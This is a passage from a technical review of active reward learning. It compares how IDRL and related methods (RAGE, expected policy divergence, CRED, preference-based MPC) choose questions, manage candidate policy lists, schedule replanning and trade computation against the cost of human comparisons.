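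Lindner and colleagues show that IDRL's problem is a special case when the states are finite, the candidate set is fixed and the answers are linear in the rewards. The candidates' visitation vectors form one list, the questions form the other, and the rewards are the hidden weights. RAGE works in rounds. In each round it divides its questions in the proportions λ that solve

minimise over λ: max over surviving pairs of v′A⁻¹v, where A = Σ λᵢcᵢcᵢ′.

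Here v is the difference between two visitation vectors and cᵢ holds the weights of question i. The variance of the estimated difference in return is v′A⁻¹v, up to a constant for noise and the number of questions. RAGE divides its questions equally among the three items if A, B and C all survive, and equally between A and B if only those two survive.

With a completely flat prior, IDRL chooses its pair by maximising the same expression, except that A counts the questions IDRL has already asked. At each step, it then greedily picks the single question that reduces the expression most, whereas RAGE plans a whole batch. Lindner and colleagues describe IDRL's two separate choices as an approximation to RAGE's combined problem, which they consider infeasible to solve in their setting.

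The two methods differ more in how policies leave the set. RAGE keeps a set of plausibly optimal options and ensures that the largest gap in it shrinks exponentially from round to round. A Bayesian learner could use a rule in the same spirit, removing policy j only if some policy i satisfies

mean of G(πᵢ) − G(πⱼ) > k · (standard deviation of that difference).

In the example with the wide belief, D's mean is 1.28 standard deviations below A's reward. With k = 2, D stays on the list, but with five fresh draws it drops off 59% of the time. The width k should increase with the number of checks, and it needs to be about 3.2 to keep the total risk of a wrong removal below 5% over four rivals and twenty rounds.

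This protection requires more questions. The rule also keeps the version of D that could gain only 0.005, so the learner may keep asking questions to separate nearly equal policies. Russo cites an older proof that, on some problems, any elimination-based method needs substantially more measurements than the best adaptive rule. RAGE also starts from a complete list of options. It can't restore a policy that the planner never produced, and its guarantee doesn't carry over to IDRL's randomly redrawn list.

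### Pruning after exact and noisy answers

Regan and Boutilier treat each answer as a hard constraint on the possible reward functions, so removing some policies is completely safe. After every answer, their method runs a linear program like the one in πWitness for each policy on the list. If no possible reward function makes that policy better than the rest, the method replaces it with a new nondominated one, which improves the list without lengthening it.

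The method avoids many of these programs by storing the reward function for which the planner first found each policy. If that reward function is still consistent with the new answer, the policy is still optimal for it and can stay in the candidate set.

Pruning is safe here because the set of possible reward functions can only shrink. If, for each reward function in the set, some other listed policy beats a given policy, the same is true for any smaller set, so removing that policy never changes the best return available from the list.

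A single wrong answer invalidates this argument. In the three-route example, suppose the true value of w is 0.3, so the south route, worth 1 − w, is best. The learner asks whether w is at least 0.5, and the person mistakenly says yes. South is now worth at most 0.5 under every remaining reward function, less than the middle route's 0.6, so the method prunes it. If the learner asks again and the person correctly says no, only w = 0.5 is consistent with both answers.

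A learner that allows for mistakes can recover from one. Suppose w starts out equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person answers wrongly 10% of the time. The mistaken yes lowers the probability that south is best from 40% to 8%. A later no to the same question brings it back to 40%.

When answers are noisy, the learner should retire policies to the lookup table instead of deleting them. Their visitation vectors don't depend on the person's answers, so the learner can rescore them after each answer and restore any that now win often enough or by a wide enough margin.

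### Reserving places on a shortlist

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) describes a method for assistive robots that keeps its candidate list varied by reserving places on it. The method aims to learn what people value in a device such as an exoskeleton. In the paper's simulations, a policy is a setting of the device's control parameters. Each round, the simulated person tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one. The learner has to discover both how settings affect the person and which effects the person prefers.

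Boundary Lookahead, their rule for choosing the next setting, starts with a pool of random settings (4,000 when there are eight parameters). It ranks them using a score that is quick to compute, based on how much a comparison would reveal about the person's preferences and how much of the uncertainty about the setting's effects more trials could remove. It then shortlists the 16 settings with the highest scores, four whose effects have high reducible uncertainty, and four chosen at random, and removes any duplicates.

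For each setting on the shortlist, the learner estimates how much trying it would reduce uncertainty across a target set of the 32 settings with the highest low-compute scores. It chooses the shortlisted setting with the largest expected reduction. As in IDRL, the shortlist doesn't restrict the final policy.

The shortlist covers at most 24 of 4,000 settings, or 0.6%, so it can easily miss the most informative one. The four random places reduce the risk of ignoring a whole region. A region with 1% of the pool has a 4% chance of getting a random place in any round, and a 55% chance over 20 rounds. But a shortlisted setting may still not be selected. If the quick score leaves its region out of the target set, a trial there may reduce little of the uncertainty that the method measures. IDRL has the same weakness when it measures information only about differences between its candidates.

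With 30 simulated users, Boundary Lookahead needed about 413 comparisons to predict preferences with 10% error. A rule based only on information about preferences needed 563, and random choice needed 958. Its final policies were about as good as the information rule's when every setting was available, and better when new constraints ruled some settings out. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the reserved places contribute.

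Removing duplicates from IDRL's candidate set would reveal a collapse but not fix it, since five copies of the same policy would leave only one candidate. The learner could then fill the empty places with policies it had dropped earlier, or with policies planned for reward functions sampled from a widened posterior.

### Signs to monitor and when to stop

Three measurements help to distinguish a settled choice from a collapsed list.

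| Measurement | The choice has probably settled | The list may have collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct visitation vectors | Stays at one when the learner draws a longer list | Rises again with more draws or new training runs |
| Largest variance of a difference in return | Falls as the update formula predicts | Falls much further than predicted after a refresh |
| Value of the best question outside the set | Less than the cost of asking | More than the cost of asking |

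When counting distinct vectors, the learner should treat two as the same if rollout noise could explain their difference. The variance check takes almost no extra computation in IDRL's exact version, because the learner can compute how much an answer will change the variance before receiving it. In the three-item problem, a question about A reduces the variance of A − B from 2 to 1.5. If the largest variance is zero after the next refresh, the answer can't be the reason, so a policy must have dropped off the list.

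The value of a question outside the set is harder to measure, because it may depend on a policy that the learner hasn't found. One of the baselines in Lindner and colleagues' experiments, expected policy divergence, replans for an assumed answer to every question, which they found too expensive for large pools. A learner can afford to do this for a few questions, such as those with the most uncertain answers. An answer that is z standard deviations higher than expected changes the mean rewards by

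z · Σc / √(c′Σc + σ²).

In the example with the wide belief, suppose an answer about D has noise of variance 1. An answer two standard deviations above expectation would raise D's mean from −1.56 to about 2.0. A single planner run with the new mean finds the policy that collects D. The value formula for a single question then gives a value of at least 0.06 for asking about D. The learner should also plan for a low answer, which could reveal a replacement for the current favourite.

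A stopping rule can combine this probe with two other tests. The learner stops early only if it passes all three:

1. Repeat the previous section's test of the list with 30 new reward functions, this time measuring how far the best policy found for each one beats the policy the learner would deliver. The average estimates the expected regret and should be below a chosen limit.
2. Probe the most uncertain questions as above. None should be worth more than it costs to ask.
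3. Compare the answers to the randomly chosen questions with the predictions made before asking. The errors should be about as large as the posterior said they would be.

The first test takes as many planner runs as six refreshes of a five-policy list, so it makes sense to run it only when the signs that take less computation suggest stopping. It would miss D entirely about 4% of the time. If no new policy beats the favourite, we can say with 95% confidence that the favourite loses on at most about 10% of reward functions, but we can't say by how much. The probe partly fills this gap because it searches for rewards that could change a great deal.

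The third test is needed because the other two assume the posterior is accurate. For numerical answers, the learner divides each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation and averages the squares. The average should be close to 1. With ten independent answers, it would exceed 1.8 only about 5% of the time if the predictions were sound, but about 92% of the time if the predicted standard deviations were half what they should be. For comparisons, the learner can check whether the person prefers the predicted favourite as often as the model predicts.

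Regan and Boutilier's method stops when its computed minimax regret falls below an acceptable level. A short candidate list can make the computed regret too low, so a safer version adds the coverage error before comparing it with that level. Neither this rule nor the three tests can reveal a policy that the planner never finds.

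## Deciding how often to replan

Refreshing the candidate set less often saves planner runs, but the learner then chooses questions using policies that suited an older posterior. Whether a refresh is worthwhile depends on how long a planner run takes and how far the answers have moved the posterior since the last refresh.

### Counting planner runs

Redrawing five candidates for each of 20 questions takes 100 planner runs, while keeping one list throughout takes five. Building the question pool can also require planning. In the driving task, Lindner and colleagues planned for 200 random reward functions and used pairs of the resulting policies as possible questions.

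Some methods plan for every question in the pool. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, introduce expected policy divergence, which scores a question by how much its answer would change the policy. For each question, the learner assumes an answer, adds it to a copy of its data and updates its policy for the resulting reward model. It then measures how far this policy is from the one it would have reached without the answer:

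EPD(q) = E[ KL(policy with the answer to q, policy without it) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average is over possible answers.

Sampling many answers would take too many policy updates, so Daniel and colleagues assume either two answers, at one standard deviation above and below the expected answer, or only the higher of the two. They leave out the expected answer because it doesn't change the mean reward, and so doesn't change the policy.

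| Method over 20 questions | Planner runs before the final plan |
|---|---|
| One list of five candidates | 5 |
| New list of five after every five answers | 20 |
| New list of five for every question | 100 |
| Expected policy divergence, pool of 200, one assumed answer each | 4,020 |
| Expected policy divergence, pool of 200, two assumed answers each | 8,020 |

The last two rows include one run per round for the policy without an answer.

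Using only the higher answer halves the work but can miss good questions. In the three-item problem, A has mean 1.0 and B has mean 0.8. A high answer about B raises its mean to about 1.5, which changes the best policy from A to B. A high answer about A leaves A the best, so a question about A scores zero. Yet that question is worth as much as one about B, because a low answer would reduce A's mean to about 0.3, below B's, and A would no longer be best.

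It was practical for Daniel and colleagues to score questions this way because their policy update is a single step that reweights trials the robot has already run and fits a new policy to them. On a simulated five-link arm, their method needed fewer ratings to reach about the same reward as a standard rule that looks for outcomes likely to beat the best one so far. Under the standard rule, the robot kept requesting ratings after the policy had settled.

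Lindner and colleagues replaced this single step with a full planner run, which made the method too slow for their corridor and MuJoCo tasks. In their gridworlds, where they could run it, IDRL learned better policies than this method did with the same number of questions. They attribute this to the other method's goal, since an answer can change the policy a lot without improving its return much.

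### IDRL's refresh experiment

In the corridor tasks, Lindner and colleagues tested how much worse IDRL performs when it rebuilds its list of candidate policies less often. The learner requested ratings of 20 short clips of a robot's movement and planned with augmented random search. It built the list 20, four or two times, or only once at the start. The table gives the regret of the final policy.

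| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8 ± 1 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |
| Random questions | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |

The errors are presumably standard errors over 30 seeds, as in the paper's plots of the corridor results.

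On Swimmer, four updates kept 96% of the benefit of 20 updates. Regret was 9.0 lower than with random questions, compared with 9.4 lower for 20 updates, and this difference is well within the errors. On Ant, four updates kept 78% of the benefit, and the remaining difference is about twice its standard error. A single update kept 45% on Swimmer and 23% on Ant, but still had lower regret than all three baselines.

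A single list probably does worse because the useful questions change during learning. With regular updates, IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting position, then about other parts of the corridor as the reward model improved and the learned policy began to move the robot. A learner with a list drawn up before the first answer can't follow this shift well. It can switch between pairs of policies on the list, but it has little reason to ask about a part of the corridor that all five policies treat alike.

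Reducing the number of updates from 20 to one cut the running time from about 40 hours to about 20 on Swimmer and about 10 on Ant. The baselines took two to three hours. Lindner and colleagues don't report times for two or four updates, but we can estimate them from the time per planner run. One update instead of 20 saves 95 planner runs, so if planning accounts for the whole difference in time, each planner run took about 13 minutes on Swimmer and 19 on Ant.

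| Updates | Swimmer: estimated hours | Swimmer: regret | Ant: estimated hours | Ant: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 5.1 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 2.8 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.4 | 40 | 2.2 |

By this estimate, the first three extra hours on Swimmer reduced regret by 4.8, and the next 17 reduced it by only 0.4. Expected policy divergence with a pool of 200 would have taken about five weeks on Swimmer and more than seven weeks on Ant.

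Planning and inference both took a lot of time. With a single list, the five planner runs on Swimmer would have taken about an hour, but the whole experiment took about 20 hours. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference in running time between IDRL and the baselines to the extra inference IDRL needs to choose its questions. Refreshing the list less often therefore couldn't have cut the time on Swimmer by much more than half. It makes sense to time planning and inference separately before deciding which to speed up.

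The experiment also doesn't show why more updates helped. Each update uses newer answers, but it also adds five policies, so a learner with four updates has 20 policies and a learner with one update has five. Comparing four lists of five with a single list of 20, which would take as many planner runs, would separate these effects. Planner quality may also matter, because augmented random search sometimes fails and a new list gives the learner another chance to replace a failed run. With a more reliable planner, the learner might need fewer updates, but Lindner and colleagues did not vary planner quality separately.

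A fixed exploration policy supplied all the clips in the corridor tasks, so an old list of candidate policies could not make the question pool worse. In IDRL's neural version, some clips come from the candidates themselves, so an old list can also limit which questions the learner can ask.

### The neural version's schedule

The neural version spreads each candidate's ten million training steps over 100 evenly spaced refreshes. Changing the number of refreshes has little effect on total compute, because the candidate trains for just as long. Ten refreshes would give it a million steps on each sampled reward function, and 1,000 refreshes would give it 10,000 steps. More refreshes therefore keep the set of samples more current but make planning for each sample less accurate. Training three candidates alongside the main policy made IDRL about four times slower than its baselines, at 80 hours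 on one GPU instead of 20.

Lindner and colleagues tried seven values between 10 and 1,000 on one task, HalfCheetah, with five seeds each. They chose 100 because it performed best there, then used it for all the other tasks. Even with this tuning, IDRL did worse than asking random questions on HalfCheetah. Their choice of 100 is therefore weak evidence about what would suit another task or planner.

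Regular intervals also fit poorly with when the learner asks for comparisons. It asks for a quarter of them before training starts and spreads the rest over 1,000 batches, with the size of batch i proportional to 1/i. If the batches are evenly spaced, about 39% of these remaining comparisons arrive in the first 1% of training, and half arrive in the first 2.4%. So only about two or three of the roughly 100 refreshes happen while that first half arrives. Spacing refreshes by the number of answers would put more of them early, when the posterior changes fastest, but each candidate would have less time to train between those early refreshes.

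### Refreshing when the posterior has moved

A learner can also wait to replan until it has learned enough to justify doing so. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari (2014) use such a rule in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* for a controller that knows its cost function but not how its actions affect the system. Their algorithm, Lazy PSRL, draws a model from the posterior, plans for it, and keeps that model until the determinant of a matrix that accumulates information has doubled.

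For IDRL with a normal posterior, the natural choice of matrix is the inverse of the reward covariance Σ. An answer to a question with weights c and noise variance σ² multiplies its determinant by

1 + c′Σc / σ².

The learner can multiply these factors together after each answer and refresh when the product exceeds 2.

In the three-item problem, suppose the learner asks about A and B in turn for 20 questions. The rule triggers a refresh after answers 2, 4, 7, 11 and 17. Including the initial list, this takes 30 planner runs instead of 100. The intervals get longer because each new answer about an item adds less information than the last.

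The rule can trigger unnecessary refreshes because it counts information about every reward, including those that don't affect the choice of policy. An answer about C, which is almost never the best item, would multiply the determinant by 5 and trigger a refresh on its own. The rule also may not reduce replanning at all when there are many uncertain rewards and the answers are accurate. In IDRL's gridworld, each of the ten object types starts with variance 1, so if the noise variance is below 1, the first answer about each type triggers a refresh. The learner could use a higher threshold in such a problem.

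Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari bound the regret of their algorithm by a term of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, plus the sum of the expected planning errors over T steps. Neither this bound nor the similar one by Ouyang and colleagues covers a learner whose unknowns are the rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari also replan rarely because a controller that changes its policy too often can perform badly, a reason that doesn't apply to IDRL.

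Another approach is to check the old plans directly. In *Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Partially Known Environments* (2021), a robot updates a Gaussian process model of its surroundings as it moves. It compares the risk along its planned path before and after the update, and replans if the risk has increased. This comparison needs no planning, but it detects only increased risk on the current path, so the robot would miss an alternative that has become better. A reward learner needs to detect improved alternatives as well. If an answer raises D's mean above A's, the learner should consider the policy that collects D, even if A looks as good as before.

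IDRL can make a similar check for each candidate by saving the random numbers behind its samples. With a normal posterior, each sampled reward function is

rᵢ = μ + Lzᵢ,

where μ is the mean reward, L is a matrix with LL′ = Σ, and zᵢ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. After an answer, the learner puts the same zᵢ into the formula with the new μ and L. If no state's reward has moved by more than δ, the earlier bound on coverage error applies, and the old policy loses at most η + 2δ/(1 − γ) under the updated reward function, where η is the original planner error. Only candidates whose rewards have moved further need a new plan.

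For example, if the sampled rewards for A, B and C are 1.4, 0.3 and −2.5, A is best. If the person then rates A at 0.6, the updated sample for A is 1.08, still above B's 0.3, so the candidate can stay as it is. If the person instead rates A at −1.5, the updated sample is 0.03 and B becomes best. The learner can then take the policy for B from its lookup table, again without planning.

Reusing saved random numbers gives the learner no new chances to find a policy that is rarely optimal. To get some of those chances, the learner could replace one of its five candidates with a fresh draw after each answer. Over 20 questions, this takes 24 planner runs, and no candidate is more than four answers old. Replacing all five after every five answers takes 20 runs, and the five runs in each batch can be done in parallel.

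### Rare oracle calls in bandits

Recent bandit theory shows that some learners need very few planner runs. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Oh, 2025) studies a learner that plays up to m of d arms in each of T rounds. Standard methods call their oracle, which acts as the planner, in every round. The paper presents one algorithm that decides as it runs when to call the oracle and another that fixes the rounds for those calls in advance.

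The adaptive algorithm keeps playing the same set until one of its arms has been played often enough since that arm's last update. If the arm was played n times in its previous period, the algorithm waits for at least

1 + √(T·m·n/d)

plays in the current one. The total number of oracle calls is then of order d·log log(Tm/d). Regret is at most of order √(mdT) up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the best possible.

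The scheduled algorithm calls the oracle at rounds that grow by the rule

next round = η·√(previous round),

where η depends on T and on the number of scheduled times. With T = 10,000 and five scheduled times, these are rounds 1, 116, 1,250, 4,101 and 10,000. At each one, the algorithm finds the most promising set that contains each remaining arm. This takes up to about d calls, but they don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. The algorithm then drops an arm if even the most optimistic score of its set falls below the pessimistic score of some other set. Scheduling the calls raises the regret bound by a factor of √m.

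Kim and colleagues tested both algorithms in simulations with 20 arms and sets of up to three. Both ran faster than a standard method that called its oracle every round, but they had higher regret, slightly higher for the adaptive algorithm and somewhat more so for the scheduled one.

These guarantees don't cover IDRL. Both algorithms score each set by an upper confidence bound. An old upper bound still holds, with high probability, after new observations arrive, so the learner can keep using it for a while. IDRL's sampled reward functions may lie above or below the true one, so an old sample provides no such bound. The theorems also concern cumulative regret, whereas IDRL is judged only by its final policy. IDRL combines Thompson sampling with pure exploration, where only the final choice counts, and Kim and colleagues name both among the problems whose methods still rely on frequent oracle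 calls.

The growth rates also matter less when a person answers only a few questions. For T = 20 and four scheduled times, the same formula gives rounds 1, 5, 11 and 20, which is close to the 1, 6, 11 and 16 that regular intervals would give.

IDRL could still use one step of the scheduled algorithm, which finds, for each remaining arm, the best set that contains it, so that no arm goes unexamined. A reward learner could similarly plan, for each uncertain reward, the most promising policy that collects it. In the four-item problem, this would add the policy for D if the planner could find it.

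### Making each refresh faster

When only the rewards change, an old plan is often a good place to start the next one. The constraints in the linear program for planning contain the transition probabilities but not the rewards, so the old solution still satisfies them, and a solver can improve it for the new rewards. Training a neural policy from its old weights uses the same idea, though it can leave the candidates too similar, as we saw in the last section.

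Value iteration improves an estimate of each state's value in repeated sweeps. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so we can calculate the saving from starting with the old values instead of zero. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner wants an error of at most 0.001. Starting from zero takes up to 88 sweeps. Starting from the old values takes up to 66 if no reward has changed by more than 0.1, and up to 44 if no reward has changed by more than 0.01.

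Hou, Yeoh and Son (2014), in *Solving Uncertain MDPs by Reusing State Information and Plans*, also skip states whose values can't have changed. If no path leads from a state to the changed part of the problem, its old value is still correct. Their method groups states that can reach one another and recalculates only the groups that can reach a changed state. They tested it with value iteration on four planning problems. The table gives average running times in milliseconds.

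| Problem | From zero, all states | From zero, affected states only | From old values, all states | From old values, affected states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic | 611 | 171 | 38 | 20 |
| Navigation | 10,833 | 22 | 35 | 19 |
| Reconnaissance | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skill teaching | 88 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Starting from the old values gave most of the saving, even without skipping any states. But reuse can also slow planning. On the navigation problem, another solver with good initial estimates took 1 millisecond to plan from scratch and 19 milliseconds with reuse, because finding the reusable states took more time than reusing them saved.

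IDRL would probably save less. Hou and colleagues changed the transition probabilities of a single state in each test, whereas a new draw from the posterior can change the reward of almost every state. In a gridworld, a robot can usually go back the way it came, so most states can reach one another and a change anywhere affects nearly all their values. The old values would still be a reasonable starting point, especially if the learner reuses its random numbers so that the sampled rewards change less.

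The learner can also plan in the background while the person answers the next question. This works if a planner run takes less time than a few answers. On Swimmer, one run takes an estimated 13 minutes, while 20 questions at 30 seconds each take ten, so a refresh started after the first answer would finish after the last question. With five processors and a planner that takes a minute per run, the list would lag by only two answers. For a comparison between two clips, the learner could remove the lag by planning for both possible answers while the person decides. This takes ten runs instead of five, and the learner discards half of them.

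A more ambitious option is to train one policy that takes the reward weights as an input. Training would cover many weightings, so a refresh would only require new inputs. If the policy's network also predicted the discounted total of each reward feature, the learner could estimate visitation vectors in terms of those features without new rollouts. Lindner and colleagues trained separate policies instead, so their experiments don't show whether one shared policy would be accurate enough. If training it took as long as 30 ordinary planner runs, it would save time compared with refreshing for every question, but not compared with refreshing four times. A shared policy could also make the same mistake for every reward function, which cross-scoring would not reveal. The learner should therefore compare it with a few separately trained policies before relying on it.

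### A refresh procedure

For a session of about 20 questions, these methods can work together as follows:

1. Time one planner run and one round of question selection. Reserve enough runs for the final plan and for the stopping tests, then divide the rest by the number of candidates to get the number of lists the learner can afford.
2. Build the first list with the planner checks described earlier. Save each policy with its visitation vector, its sampled reward function and the random numbers behind that sample.
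3. After each answer, update the posterior and rescore all the stored policies. If a stored policy has become the best one for a candidate's updated sample, put it on the list in that candidate's place.
4. Refresh the list if the determinant has grown past the chosen threshold, if the largest variance between candidates has fallen much further than the answer can explain, or if five answers have passed since the last refresh.
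5. At each refresh, draw new reward functions. Start some planner runs from old policies and at least one from scratch, and move the replaced policies to the lookup table.
6. Refresh once more before stopping early, since an old list can make the choice look settled.

The limit of five answers in step 4 corresponds to four updates over 20 questions, which worked well on Swimmer and less well on Ant. The learner can adjust this limit during the session. After each refresh, it can compute which question the old list would have chosen and how much that question would reduce the variance between the new list's leading pair. The learner can wait longer before the next refresh if the old list's question does nearly as well as the new one's, but should refresh sooner if it does much worse. This comparison needs only the visitation vectors and the posterior, so it takes no extra planner runs.

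## When planner-based questions are worth their cost

Two simpler rules need no candidate set and use a planner only to compute the final policy. One picks questions at random from the pool. The other picks the question where the reward is most uncertain, which in IDRL's exact version is the question whose answer has the highest variance. The extra planning is worthwhile only if it leads to a better policy than these rules do, or to an equally good one with fewer answers.

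In the three-item problem, A and B are nearly tied for best, while C is almost certainly worse but has the most uncertain reward. Suppose the learner can ask two questions.

| Rule | Questions | Average fall in regret |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL with an exact planner | A and B | 0.31 |
| Most uncertain reward | C, then A or B | 0.20 |
| Random | Any two, with repeats | 0.21 |

Asking about the most uncertain reward is no better than asking at random here, because the first question goes to C. That rule would need a third question to cover all three items and match IDRL's result after two. Planning therefore saves one question, and it could save far more with a hundred items and still only two contenders.

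### IDRL against the cheaper rules

The gridworld experiments test this idea without planner error, because Lindner and colleagues solved every sampled reward function exactly. Each grid had 100 cells and contained two objects of each of ten types. Over 30 random seeds, IDRL found better policies after a limited number of questions than both rules that need less computation.

Random questions are a weak baseline when each question is about a single cell. Eighty of the cells are empty floor, so it would take about 146 random questions on average to cover all ten object types. A learner that asks about the most uncertain reward needs only about ten, if the answers are accurate. IDRL can skip some of those ten by ignoring objects that walls make unreachable.

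Two smaller environments isolate other reasons for IDRL's advantage. In Chain, a row of 20 positions, both actions move the agent right in the first ten positions, so the rewards there can't affect its choices. In Junction, one branch gives a steady reward of 0.8, while the other has a higher peak but a lower average. Expected improvement is a poor guide to which branch is better because it targets the highest single reward. IDRL learned better policies than the other methods in both environments, although it usually predicted rewards across the whole state space less accurately.

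IDRL also did best in the driving task, but its advantage over information gain about the reward was small. One likely reason is that the reward had only four features besides a constant, so there was little irrelevant information to avoid. The questions also compared policies that the planner had already produced, so planning had already narrowed the pool available to information gain. Maximum-regret questions, which also need precomputed policies, did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference because the original code was not public.

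In the corridor tasks, where IDRL had its clearest advantage, choosing questions by information gain about the reward did slightly worse than choosing them at random. Under a linear reward model, ratings tend to be most uncertain for clips with large feature values, such as fast movement, whether or not a good policy would move that way.

The largest test used eight standard MuJoCo tasks, a neural reward model and Soft Actor-Critic. Lindner and colleagues ran five seeds per task and gave every method 1,400 simulated comparisons between clips of 40 time steps. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies significantly faster than both rules that need less computation.

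The average combines very different results across tasks. IDRL was clearly ahead on Hopper and about level on Walker2d, but on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, it did worse than asking random questions. Five seeds are few for a planner whose results vary this much between runs. The average is reasonable evidence that planner-based questions can help in large problems, but it doesn't predict whether they will help on a new task.

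### The pool or the ranking

IDRL also had more questions to choose from than its competitors in the MuJoCo tests. All the methods could ask about clips from the current policy, but IDRL could also ask about clips from its three candidate policies. These candidates optimise different sampled rewards, so their clips may show behaviour that the current policy never produces. Even a random question about such clips might be useful.

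Lindner and colleagues therefore ran IDRL without clips from the candidate policies. It usually did worse, but it did better on Swimmer. They suggest that much of the variation in their results may come from which questions were available, and that other ways of exploring could produce better pools of questions.

| How the learner chooses a question | Clips from the current policy only | Clips from the candidates as well |
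|---|---|---|
| IDRL's rule | Tested | Tested |
| Information gain about the reward | Tested | Not tested |
| Random | Tested | Not tested |

The first column compares the rules on similar pools, though the pools still diverge because each method learns a different policy. The first row shows what the extra clips add to IDRL. The missing tests would show whether random questions from the larger pool do as well as IDRL. If they did, the learner would still need varied policies to generate clips, but it would not need visitation vectors or the search for the most uncertain pair. Adding random actions to the current policy might also provide enough variety, with much less computation than three extra policies require.

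### A break-even calculation

The MuJoCo version of IDRL took about 80 GPU-hours, compared with about 20 for the cheaper rules. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra 60 hours cost $120. If each comparison takes one minute for a person paid $30 an hour, it costs $0.50, so $120 would buy 240 comparisons. If a cheaper rule needs 1,400 comparisons to reach some level of performance, IDRL breaks even if it reaches that level with 1,160, or about 17% fewer.

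In general, the required saving is

(extra GPU-hours × price per hour) / (comparisons under the cheaper rule × price per comparison).

| Price per comparison | GPU at $1 an hour | GPU at $2 an hour | GPU at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 43% | 86% | Cannot break even |
| $0.50 | 9% | 17% | 34% |
| $2 | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| $10 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Planning is worth the computation when a specialist has to watch long clips to answer, since almost any reduction in the number of questions justifies it. Random questions are hard to improve on when each answer takes a few seconds and costs a few cents.

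The 17% figure slightly favors IDRL because a quarter of the 1,400 comparisons arrive before policy training starts. Trained candidates can influence only the other 1,050, and saving 240 of those means saving 23%. The experiment gave every method the same number of comparisons, so it shows which method produced better policies but doesn't directly measure how many comparisons IDRL could save.

A learner with a faster rule for choosing questions could also use the computing time it saves to train several final policies. With 80 GPU-hours, a learner that asked random questions could train four on its learned reward and keep the best, which would reduce the risk of delivering a failed plan. Lindner and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of answers, not equal computing time, so their results don't show which use of the extra 60 hours is better.

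The calculation also assumes that simulation takes little time or computation. Training three candidates for ten million steps each adds 30 million steps, which would take more than 17 days of continuous movement on a physical robot running at 20 steps a second. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that easy interaction with the environment is unrealistic in many applications.

### Three recent alternatives

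*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) plans for sampled rewards as IDRL does, but uses the plans differently. It draws many sets of reward weights from the posterior, keeps a diverse subset, and plans a trajectory for each. The person then compares the two trajectories that would reveal most about the weights as a whole. *CRED* also searches for an environment that makes this comparison most informative, for example by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road.

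With ten simulated users per task, the learned rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee, and 0.906 for a delivery robot. The method generally learned faster or more accurately than versions that didn't plan for sampled rewards or didn't search over environments. In the delivery task, however, random trajectories in random environments were competitive.

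A study with 25 people suggests another benefit of planning. Each person answered six questions per method in each task. In the delivery task, the median correlation was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. For the robot arm, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. People also rated CRED's comparisons easier to make, with a median of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5. Planned trajectories are meant to reach the goal, whereas random ones may wander. If easier questions take less time or produce fewer mistakes, planning could be worth more than the break-even calculation suggests.

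These results don't show how planner quality affects the questions, because Tung and colleagues used a different planner for each task: proximal policy optimisation for the lander, a trajectory optimiser called CHOMP for the arm and value iteration for the delivery robot. Their method may tolerate planner errors better than IDRL, because a comparison with a badly planned trajectory can still reveal something about the weights. In IDRL, a bad plan can lead to questions about an irrelevant difference. However, searching over environments requires much more planning. Planning for five sets of weights in each of ten environments would take 50 planner runs for a single question.

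Model predictive control offers a more direct comparison between generating questions and choosing them from a fixed pool. This kind of controller plans a short way ahead, applies the first step of its plan, then plans again. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) learn the objective that the controller should minimise. Their test system has three masses connected by springs, and a simulated person prefers whichever trajectory settles sooner.

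The first rule chooses from a pool of 280 pairs of trajectories recorded in advance. It multiplies the learner's uncertainty about which trajectory is preferred by a measure of diversity, which is the pair's distance from earlier questions plus the distance between its two trajectories. The distance between the two trajectories matters because the learner is always uncertain about nearly identical ones, even though comparing them teaches it little. The second rule generates a new question each time by picking an unfamiliar starting state and comparing the current controller with a randomly chosen earlier one.

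Both rules started with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. El Hasnaouy and colleagues then used 200 starting states to compare the resulting controllers with one trained on all 300 pairs.

| Training questions | Average settling time, in steps | Longest settling time | Starts where the simulated person preferred it to the 300-pair controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, chosen from the pool | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
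| 40, half generated with the current controller | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |
| All 300 | 8.86 | 17 | (comparison controller) |

Both rules did better than random selection with the same number of labelled pairs. Generating questions with the current controller gave no clear advantage over choosing them from the pool, and its settling times were longer. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that the generating rule has no exploration term and can get stuck, much like a reward learner whose candidates all come from one part of the problem.

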